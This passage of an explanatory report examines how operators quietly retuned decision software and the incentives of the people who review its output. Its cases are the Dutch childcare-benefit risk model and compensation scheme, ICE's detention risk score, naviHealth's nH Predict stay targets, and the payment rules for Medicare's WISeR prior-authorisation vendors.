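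The department stopped using the model in July 2020, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021). The government published documents about how the model worked more than a year later, with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). By contrast, state secretary Palmen-Schlangen (2025) explained the considerations behind the successor selection model in a letter to parliament before the department put it into definitive use.

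The allowance is still paid in advances. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in late 2025, the government said the department classes any childcare repayment above €1,000 as large.

### Discrimination, the law or money?

Amnesty International concludes that the model amounted to racial profiling, but calls it a small though important part of the scandal. People outside the Netherlands often go further and describe the whole scandal as the work of a racist algorithm.

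The 2020 House of Representatives inquiry hardly discussed the model, mainly because parliament had left risk profiles out of its remit. It blamed legislators for passing inflexible laws, the tax authority for treating parents as a group, and the courts for failing to protect individuals. A second inquiry had a wider remit, and its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024), confirmed that the use of data had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also blamed budget cuts and members of parliament, who, along with journalists, had pushed for a harder line on fraud.

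These explanations mostly concern different parts of the process. The model and CAF helped determine which families suffered, while the repayment rule determined how much they lost. If the department had only removed the citizenship indicator in 2013, a check on the mother in the earlier example would still have led to a demand for €10,000. With proportionate repayment, an unfairly selected parent would have faced a delay and a demand for €1,000 or less. The repayment rule therefore probably caused more of the financial damage. That does not excuse the discrimination, which made some families more likely to face the rule.

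The evidence only partly supports the idea that officials tuned thresholds to raise revenue. The department had a savings requirement and moved staff away from objections to meet it. The money also paid for more checks. An internal draft, *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), likewise attributes the additional checks to a "fraud business case". The second House of Representatives inquiry concluded that such business cases gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where none existed, and that this reinforced the tough policy.

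But the evidence does not show that revenue was the reason for any of the three settings. The department adopted full repayment four years before the business case existed, and the tax authority tried to soften that rule a year after the business case began, which suggests it was not trying to collect as much as possible. The documented explanation for the lower standard of doubt is pressure to fight fraud. No published record shows anyone moving the model's cut-off to raise more money. The savings requirement probably made a harsh system harder to relax, but political alarm about fraud and a strict reading of the law had more to do with creating it.

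### Compensation and the number of victims

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the CAF 11 families in August 2017, but the government at first regarded their case as isolated. It began to recognise the scale of the problem in 2019. After the first parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud. The cabinet resigned the following month.

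The government initially expected several thousand victims. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, according to Amnesty International, and 19,000 of them had received compensation. Later, the number compensated reached 44,000.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 were not really victims. It based this on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' summary, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the payments to these people come to at least €600 million.

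The dispute concerns letters that the tax authority sent before it stopped a parent's allowance. The government had decided that a parent who received no such letter was a victim of bias, because she had no chance to defend herself. Officials running the compensation scheme believed parents who said they had received nothing. But the tax authority's records of its letters showed that many of the parents had been warned. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries knew about the records and blocked their use. The government's own auditors concluded earlier in 2026 that the records were undoubtedly accurate.

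The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said that when the scheme began, people widely assumed the records were incomplete, and that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. Believing the parents was understandable after officials had refused to for years, but it greatly lowered the standard of proof, so the scheme paid more people who were not victims.

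The figure of 44,000 is therefore the number of people who qualified for compensation, not a reliable count of the parents whom the tax authority falsely accused. If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, but the total number of victims could be higher because some may never have applied. The letters also do not always establish whether a parent was a victim, since a parent who received a warning may still have had to repay a year's allowance over a missing signature.

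## US immigration detention: rewriting a risk score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants, uses a risk score to help decide whom to detain while a deportation case is pending. It introduced the score, the Risk Classification Assessment, in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and across the country by the end of January 2013. Officials in the Obama administration hoped it would lead officers to detain fewer people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. ICE repeatedly changed the scoring, and from June 2017 the tool could not recommend release for anyone.

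ICE did not publish the scoring. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed it from more than 1,700 pages of records obtained after years of requests and a lawsuit. The government at first told them it had no records on how the tool measured risk. They found 19 versions up to 2016, with major changes in January 2014 and February 2015.

### Two scores and a table

The law requires ICE to detain some people regardless of their risk, including many with certain criminal convictions. ICE can detain the others, release them, or set a bond they must pay to leave detention.

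An officer first records whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The computer then calculates two scores from government databases and the officer's interview.

The public safety score depends mainly on criminal history. In the original version, the charge or conviction that brought someone to ICE's attention added 2 points for low severity, 4 for moderate, 6 for high and 7 for the highest. Other convictions added points, usually fewer if they were old. Suspected gang membership added 7 points. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence also added 7, the same as intentional homicide.

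The flight score estimated whether someone would flee. Having no stable address added 2 points, and a final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5. Having a lawyer subtracted 1 point, and having a US-citizen spouse or child subtracted 2.

The tool rated each score low, medium or high and looked up the pair of ratings in a table. The table gave these recommendations for people whom ICE was free to release and who had no special vulnerability.

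| Public safety risk | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
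| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | Medium | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |
| High | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

The suggested bond was $1,000 times the sum of the public safety and flight scores, so scores of 12 and −4 gave $8,000.

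The officer could disagree with the recommendation and explain why. A supervisor then made the final decision, and had to write a justification if they overrode the tool. They did not have to write one if the tool had left the case to them. A detainee could ask an immigration judge for release, but often waited weeks for a hearing, and neither the detainee nor the judge saw the score.

Even the tool's original version rarely recommended release. Early in the national rollout, it did so for 0.8 percent of people. Supervisors released 10 percent, presumably mostly people whose cases the tool had left to them. But they also detained 76 percent without bond, while the tool recommended this for 47 percent. ICE detained 63 percent of the people it had identified as having special vulnerabilities and was free to release.

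### One man under three sets of rules

A hypothetical man overstayed a visa several years ago. He has a lawyer and owns the home where he has long lived with his wife and their child, a US citizen. The police have charged him with possessing cocaine, and he has no other record.

| | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug charge | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Public safety level** | Low (0 to 4) | Medium (4 to 8) | Medium (4 to 8) |
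| Overstayed a visa | Not counted | Not counted | 7 |
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the same address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Child is a US citizen | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Owns property | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 | −1 | Not counted |
| Total flight score | −6 | −13 | 3 |
| **Flight level** | Low (−5 or below) | Low (−2 or below) | Medium (2 to 8) |
| **Recommendation** | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |

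The man's circumstances are the same in every column. In January 2014 ICE doubled the points for his charge and lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from 4 to 3. Neither change alone would have made him a medium risk. In February 2015 ICE added 7 points for the overstayed visa and gave him less credit for his family and home. It also began recommending detention without bond for people with two medium risk ratings, whose cases it had previously left to supervisors.

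Some of the changes favoured migrants. In 2014 ICE reduced the severity it assigned to petty theft and illegal re-entry, and started recommending release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. In 2015 it stopped counting most traffic offences. Under the 2014 rules, two of these offences within five years were enough to rate someone a medium risk to public safety.

### How a date replaced flight risk

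The February 2015 version followed new enforcement priorities the Obama administration announced in November 2014. The top category included people convicted of serious crimes (Koulish, 2018, *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*). The second included people who had entered the country unlawfully after 1 January 2014.

ICE rewrote the flight score to match. Unlawful entry after that date added 14 points, while family, property and other ties could subtract at most 6. These entrants therefore scored at least 8, the top of the medium range, and were rated high risk if they lacked even one of those ties. ICE stopped counting most of the older factors, including past absconding.

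A fixed cutoff date is a poor way to identify recent arrivals, who are plausibly more likely to disappear because they have had less time to put down roots. A woman who arrived in February 2014 would still have received 14 points in October 2016, after more than two years in the country, while someone who arrived in December 2013 received none. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights, but received no documents containing any. They cite court data showing that most newly arrived asylum seekers attend their hearings.

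A recent date of entry did not by itself lead the tool to recommend detention. If a recent arrival had a low public safety score, the tool left the decision to a supervisor. The supervisor saw that the person was rated a "high" flight risk, but had to look further to see that the date of entry was the reason.

The public safety score had a similar problem from the start. ICE gave a drunk-driving charge 7 points when deciding whether to detain someone, but removed this extra weight when deciding how much security the person needed in detention. Evans and Koulish argue that the designers knew the 7 points overstated the danger. Their argument is persuasive because how dangerous a person is doesn't depend on which decision ICE is making.

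### Editing the score to match its users

By February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations, most often because it recommended bond for people in a fast-track deportation process whom they were detaining without bond. ICE corrected this flaw in the tool within months.

The next most common reason was drunk driving. Some field offices automatically detained anyone charged with it, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Supervisors refused the recommended bond in about 30 percent of these cases. ICE had introduced the tool partly to make decisions consistent across the country, but it let the offices keep their own policies and planned to change the scoring if necessary.

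In January 2014 ICE headquarters told field offices that it had changed the tool's scoring to bring it closer to ICE's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" its staff were making. Headquarters expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result. The message is unusually direct evidence of why an operator changed a setting. According to government figures reported by VICE, the override rate fell from nearly 22 percent in the tool's first year to 7.6 percent after the 2014 changes.

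Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied how often officers disagreed with the tool in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers disagreed more often when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety than when it rated someone a high risk.

| Version | Officers' disagreement, low public safety risk | Officers' disagreement, high public safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (in use after the 2012 election) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
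| 6.3 (May 2015 to October 2016) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Officers almost stopped disagreeing with the tool about high-risk people, probably because the later version recommended detention without bond, the harshest outcome. The earlier version had recommended bond for them, so an officer who wanted to refuse it had to object.

Koulish and Calvo call part of the gap between the two columns "punitive bias". Measurable differences in cases and offices explained 10.2 of the 14.9 percentage points in the earlier version, but only 8.7 of the 18.6 points in the later one. The rest may reflect a preference for detention, fear of blame if a released person commits a crime, or facts that officers knew but the data did not include.

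Politics may have played a part too. On 26 September 2016 the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers had been disagreeing with about 26 percent of low-risk ratings, but this rose to 43.5 percent the next day and 53.1 percent the day after. These figures are noisy because there were only about 115 such cases a day, and the estimated effect of the endorsement is barely statistically significant.

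### Why a falling override rate says little about accuracy

Suppose supervisors will detain 60 out of 100 people with a drug charge, whatever the tool recommends.

| Recommendation for all 100 | Detained | Released | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Supervisor decides | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Detain | 60 | 40 | 40 |

ICE could cut overrides by a third if it recommended detention for everyone, and eliminate them if it made no recommendations. Neither change would help it learn which of the 100 people were dangerous.

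The override rate measures only how often the staff and the tool disagree. To measure accuracy, ICE would need to know how many people at each risk level missed a hearing or committed a crime after release. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had used such results to adjust the scoring. Detention also makes this evidence harder to collect, because ICE cannot observe whether the people it detains would have missed a hearing if released. If the tool wrongly rates a group as high risk and ICE detains nearly all of them, ICE will have little evidence of the error.

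Override rates can also change while the tool stays the same. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' disagreement with version 2.3 fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent in a year. With version 6.3, it rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached.

### Removing "release" in June 2017

ICE had already removed bond from the tool's possible recommendations in February 2015, and bond offers in the New York area nearly stopped. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that ICE offered bond there to 1,111 detainees in 2013, 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. Supervisors could still override the tool and set a bond, but they almost never did.

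On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool. It also changed the flight-risk scores and cut the share of cases left to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions made just before and just after the change. The mix of people ICE arrests is unlikely to change much overnight, so a sudden jump on that date is probably due to the software.

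Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. The study cannot separate the effect of removing the release option from that of the new flight-risk scores.

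ICE has given no clear public reason for the change. VICE, citing a Reuters investigation, linked it to President Trump's "zero tolerance" policy on illegal immigration. In a statement to VICE, ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke confirmed that the tool no longer had a release option and said that deportation officers always make the final decision. He also said the tool could still make bond recommendations. That conflicts with Hausman's account and with the data in a New York Civil Liberties Union court declaration (NYCLU 2020), which put the end of bond recommendations at about February 2015. When someone requested the documents ICE had produced while modifying the tool, ICE found 21 pages.

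The timing suggests that ICE was again editing the tool to match its users' decisions, as well as carrying out a new president's policy. In February 2017 the homeland security secretary told officers to stop distinguishing between immigration violators by criminal history or risk. Koulish and Evans found that overrides in New York for people with a low public safety risk then rose from about 15 percent to almost 40 percent by May. Overrides fell quickly once the tool stopped recommending release.

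### Why the fall was larger in New York

In 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued over what they called a no-release policy at ICE's New York office. According to The Intercept, their analysis found that 53 percent of low-risk people faced detention without bond from 2013 to June 2017, and 97 percent from then until September 2019. The share who avoided it fell from 47 percent to 3 percent, a far larger drop than Hausman found.

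Both findings can be right, mainly because they describe different groups. Hausman's percentages cover all decisions nationwide, including many that could hardly have gone another way because of mandatory detention laws. Those laws keep the tool from working "in a majority of cases", according to research described in the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws*. Low-risk people were the ones the tool used to recommend for release, so they had the most to lose from the change.

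For example, suppose 10 out of 100 people are low risk. Before the change, ICE releases 5 of them and 5 of the other 90. Afterwards it releases none of the 10 but still releases 5 of the 90. The release rate falls from 10 to 5 percent overall, and from 50 percent to zero among low-risk people.

The New York comparison also covers several years, so it includes the effects of causes other than the software change. According to Koulish and Evans, the share of people released after low ratings on both scores had already dropped from 50–70 percent to 30–40 percent after February 2015. Officers' resistance also grew in the spring of 2017, before the software change. Hausman's method measures only the sudden drop in June.

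The New York office may also have been stricter than others. The lawsuit alleged that since 2017 its staff had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1 percent of the time, and that immigration judges later released about 40 percent of ICE's detainees on bond.

### May a government put its priorities into a risk score?

Elected governments are entitled to set enforcement priorities, and ICE cannot arrest or detain everyone in the country unlawfully. Presidents Obama and Trump both announced their priorities publicly. ICE told staff in an early guide that the tool's purpose was to support enforcement priorities. Supervisors are arguably more accountable when they follow an elected president's policy than when they follow the customs of a field office.

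This defence justifies having priorities better than it justifies calling them risks. The US Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent danger and make sure people attend their proceedings. Evans and Koulish argue that detaining people for other reasons is unconstitutional. If ICE had openly told supervisors to detain people because they had arrived recently, lawyers could have challenged the instruction. A federal court had rejected detention as a deterrent when the Obama administration's lawyers openly argued for it. By adding 14 points to a flight score, ICE achieved much the same result without having to defend it before a judge.

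Secrecy also shielded ordinary mistakes from scrutiny. The tool treated detention as mandatory for anyone facing deportation for violating a protection order, although Congress had not listed that violation as a ground for mandatory detention. Evans and Koulish think this error may have affected thousands of people.

The documented reasons for the changes are to reduce overrides and to follow the president's priorities. There is little evidence that money drove them. Until 2017 Congress required ICE to maintain a minimum number of detention beds, 34,000 in the final year of the requirement, which may have encouraged ICE to keep them full. But no published document connects the scoring to the beds, and ICE estimated that each detainee cost it $133 a day.

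### The court order and the tool's later use

In March 2020 a federal court found the New York no-release policy unlawful and ordered ICE to return to its practices from before mid-2017. About eight months later the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the order. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, an ICE official had testified that the New York office had made no substantive changes to its custody policies to comply with the order. The plaintiffs said the office was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

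ICE kept using the tool nationwide. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, but ICE released 3 percent of them, according to HSToday's account of a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. These are the latest figures available, so it is unclear how much ICE relies on the tool in 2026 or which version it uses.

The inspector general was worried about releases that went against the tool's recommendation. Staff had not adequately justified 190 of the 266 releases sampled. The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not reassigned its work. The inspector general also counted 11,608 of the 11,754 people released as high flight risks. That number may be a poor measure of how many were likely to disappear, because ICE had replaced most of the original flight-risk factors in 2015 and, according to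 the plaintiffs in New York, had changed the score again in 2017 to rate many long-standing residents as high risks.

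## Targets and pay for the people who review the output

ICE edited its risk score until it matched its officers' decisions more often. Former staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for insurers, say managers instead pushed staff to agree with the software. An operator can retune a system without changing its code by giving the people who apply its output a new target or a new way to earn money.

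### How naviHealth turned a forecast into a target

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The government pays these plans a fixed monthly amount per member regardless of how much care the member needs, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains. A plan therefore saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner.

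naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, gathers the patient's medical records and either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

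UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth told the case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the software had forecast. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent.

Several former employees thought the forecasts were useful and objected only to how managers applied them. One said that staff had once used the tool to anticipate the length of a stay, but later had to make its predictions come true. But the forecasts influenced coverage decisions even before the purchase. In 2019 the software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client that UnitedHealth did not own, stopped paying on the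 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called that decision "at best, speculative".

### What a 1 percent margin allows

On a forecast of 16.6 days, 3 percent is about half a day and 1 percent is about four hours. Because naviHealth applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group, no single patient faced a four-hour limit. With a 1 percent target, ten patients allotted 100 days in total could together stay 101. One patient could stay an extra week if others left early.

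The target was still very tight. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of eight days. Suppose also that a case manager handles 400 patients a year, each with a forecast of 16.6 days, and lets each one stay exactly as long as necessary.

| Margin | Extra time if applied to one patient | Extra days shared by 25 patients | Chance of missing the target over a year |
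|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 hours | 12.5 | 11% |
| 1% | 4 hours | 4.2 | 34% |

With the narrower margin, a third of case managers who made no mistakes would miss the target by chance. They could protect themselves only by sending some patients home early. If the forecasts were even half a day too short on average, most of these case managers would miss the target with either margin.

The change from 3 to 1 percent may have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. A patient who leaves after two days of a forecast 16.6-day stay frees 14.6 days, which is more than the total margin for 25 patients in either year. If naviHealth excluded short stays in 2022, the new target could have been easier to meet than the old one. It would also have rewarded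 a case manager when a patient became ill enough to return to hospital.

### Pressure on staff and the company's reply

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, who lost her job in 2023, said her managers cited the target among other performance goals. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

naviHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was one of several measures of performance, and that when someone missed it, supervisors looked into the reasons.

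These replies do not address the main problem. A doctor may make every final decision, but the case manager chooses which patients to recommend for more days and what to tell the doctor about them. If she expects trouble for exceeding the forecast, she may never send the doctor a request. Even when case managers did ask, the doctors did not always listen. In 2021 some staff complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

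Managers also tracked appeals. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former case manager said that as soon as a patient won an appeal, she had to request new medical records so the company could start another review. She said the company almost always issued another denial, so the patient got only a few more days of care. naviHealth said it may issue a new denial because the patient no longer faces an obstacle to going home, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer. If an operator can make the same decision again a few days later, a reversal costs it much less than in the earlier payoff formula.

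On 8 November 2023 the company's managers also told case reviewers to use more of their own discretion. Until then, reviewers could not approve nursing-home rehabilitation for most people who already lived in a nursing home, or for some patients with dementia or open wounds. They had to send these requests to naviHealth's doctors, who usually refused them, according to a current and a former employee. As at EviCore, sending more cases to doctors probably meant more refusals.

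Federal auditors were about to begin checking insurers' denials. naviHealth said the timing was unrelated to the audits and that an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of the cases. It disputed that its doctors almost always refused such cases, but also said it did not know its denial rates.

Since January 2024, Medicare has required private plans to judge each patient's circumstances instead of relying on software that ignores them. UnitedHealthcare said its practices already complied. The rule governs how an insurer decides a case but would not obviously stop an insurer from setting a length-of-stay target for its staff.

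### The Senate's figures and the Lokken lawsuit

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using the company naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding. The increase is good evidence that something changed, but the insurer introduced the company and the software together, and the documented targets came later. The denial rate alone cannot separate their effects or show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

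The court is hearing a lawsuit by the family of Gene Lokken and other patients. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases its 90 percent error rate for nH Predict on the share of contested denials that patients got reversed. News reports often say the lawsuit revealed this error rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate among all denials could be much lower. The complaint also claims that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. In Medicare Advantage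 itself, according to Potter, patients appealed about 12 percent of refused prior authorization requests in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one refusal in ten, and it is not known how many of the remaining refusals were wrong.

The surviving claims concern a promise in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company says they did. In March 2026 the court ordered it to hand over records going back to November 2017 on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care, as well as documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The court did not require the software's source code or data, so the staff records may be the more revealing evidence.

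No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### How Medicare pays the WISeR vendors

Traditional Medicare has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

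A vendor earns money when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that CMS starts from the average cost of the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The vendor earns nothing for an approval and bears the cost of every review. By contrast, Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for their reviews whatever they decide.

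As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The vendor receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, and nothing if the refusal is reversed on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can end a vendor's contract.

A vendor that loses its payment when a refusal is reversed can still profit from wrongful refusals, though less than before. Suppose a lasting refusal earns the vendor $300 and doctors get 70 percent of wrongful refusals reversed. A wrongful refusal then earns $90 on average, so the vendor profits if the additional work costs less than that. It gains most when doctors give up, because it keeps the full $300.

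The quality adjustment reduces a vendor's pay by only 5 to 10 percent when its scores are low, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial and has released about 1,000 pages of them. With 1,000 lasting refusals at $300 each, a vendor earns $300,000, or $270,000 after the largest reduction. It would need 112 more lasting refusals to make up the difference. A vendor that became careless and refused 20 percent more requests would therefore earn more, unless CMS withheld its payments or removed it from the trial.

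### Denials and delays in the first months

Two of the vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. On 17 March CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

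These numbers are consistent with the incentive, but they do not prove that vendors refused valid requests to earn more. CMS chose services that it suspected doctors were overusing, so many refusals were to be expected. Officials also told the Washington Post, in remarks repeated in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, that approval rates should rise as doctors learn what documents to send. A refusal over a missing document is weak evidence about whether the patient needed the treatment. The share of refusals later reversed would help show whether vendors refused valid requests, though it would miss patients whose doctors gave up. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

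The evidence of delays is stronger. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In February the New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Hanson also cites an April survey in which 16 Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to gain approval. Most of this looks like the result of a rushed launch, since a slow answer earns the vendor nothing and can lower its quality score.

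CMS says the trial will reduce wasteful care without changing what Medicare covers. It has signed contracts for an evaluation, according to EFF, but has published no results. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. Congress may stop it sooner, although the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government, including the trial, expires on 11 December 2026.

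### The vendor that planned to approve everything

Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS about a month before the launch that it had not finished or fully tested its software. Because CMS would not postpone the start date, Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. The trial's most generous setting was therefore adopted because the software was late, and it went against Innovaccer's financial interest, since the company earns nothing from approvals.

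Patients had to wait despite automatic approval. In March, Ohio doctors were still complaining of long delays, and one had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare issues for each request. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments because its online portal had not opened on time.

By August Innovaccer was approving about 80 percent of cases, down from 100 percent, according to its slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). The records suggest that the rate fell because the company had started reviewing requests, not because it had tightened its rules to earn more. Either way, a patient's request could fail in August when it would have passed in January.

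### Do human reviewers correct the software?

CMS and UnitedHealth both cite the requirement that a clinician approve each refusal. The protection this provides depends on how much time the clinician has and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software.

A hypothetical reviewer spends eight hours a day checking refusals proposed by software, 20 percent of which are wrong. Reading a file carefully takes 20 minutes and catches 80 percent of the wrong refusals. Skimming takes four minutes and catches 10 percent. She reads as many files carefully as her daily quota allows and skims the rest.

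| Daily quota | Read carefully | Skimmed | Wrong refusals she misses | Share of reviewed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 60 | 15 | 45 | 9 | 15% |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 22 | 18% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, and a clinician has reviewed every refusal, as the WISeR rules require. But with a quota of 120, she removes only a tenth of the errors. These numbers are invented, but the pressure does occur in practice. One naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to process everyone correctly after her list had grown from 27 patients to 40 in a recent week.

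Time pressure makes reviewers miss errors in both directions, but a target can make them prefer errors in one direction. naviHealth's target counted days above the forecast against case managers, but not days that a patient needed and never got. This gave case managers a reason to correct forecasts that were too long and accept those that were too short.

There is little direct evidence of how reviewers behave under such pressure. EFF says research shows that AI recommendations often influence human decisions, but it does not name a study. The naviHealth accounts come from a few former and current employees. The lopsided overrides at ICE suggest that reviewers correct software mainly in the direction their employer prefers, but the officers' own views, rather than pressure from above, could explain that pattern.

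The closest experiment is Adamson and Rentschler's test of reprimands for punishing innocent people. It concerned penalties for mistakes, not advice from software, but it suggests that reviewers respond to what their employer punishes. An insurer could test this directly by giving a target to a random half of its reviewers and asking independent doctors to recheck decisions from both groups. Neither UnitedHealth nor CMS has published such a test.

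CMS bases WISeR's quality score on both accuracy and speed, so a vendor with too few clinicians may lose pay for being careless or slow. But the score can reduce a vendor's pay by at most a tenth, so if hiring enough clinicians would cost more than that, accepting the lower score is cheaper.

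## How a hidden change can be detected

Outsiders learned of most of the changes in these cases from reporters, lawsuits, regulators or former staff, sometimes years later.

| Change | How outsiders learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's low trigger speed, April 2011 | Reporters analysed ticket data | 3 years |
| Chicago's 2.9-second rule, February 2014 | Hearing judges noticed short yellows, then the inspector general reported the rule | 8 months |
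| Dutch citizenship indicator, 2013 | A regulator's questions | 6 years |
| ICE's new flight score, February 2015 | Researchers' records requests and lawsuit | 5 years |
| Robodebt's full launch, September 2016 | Recipients' stories in the press, then a lawsuit | 3 months to the first reports, 3 years to a court ruling |
| naviHealth's 1 percent target, 2023 | Internal documents and former staff | Under a year |
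| British police's return to a biased threshold, late 2024 | Internal documents | 1 year |
| Meta's limit on lost revenue, early 2025 | Internal documents | Under a year |
| HMRC's dropped payroll check, August 2025 | Claimants' calls, then questions from journalists and members of Parliament | 2 months |
| EviCore's threshold, date unknown | Former staff | Unknown |

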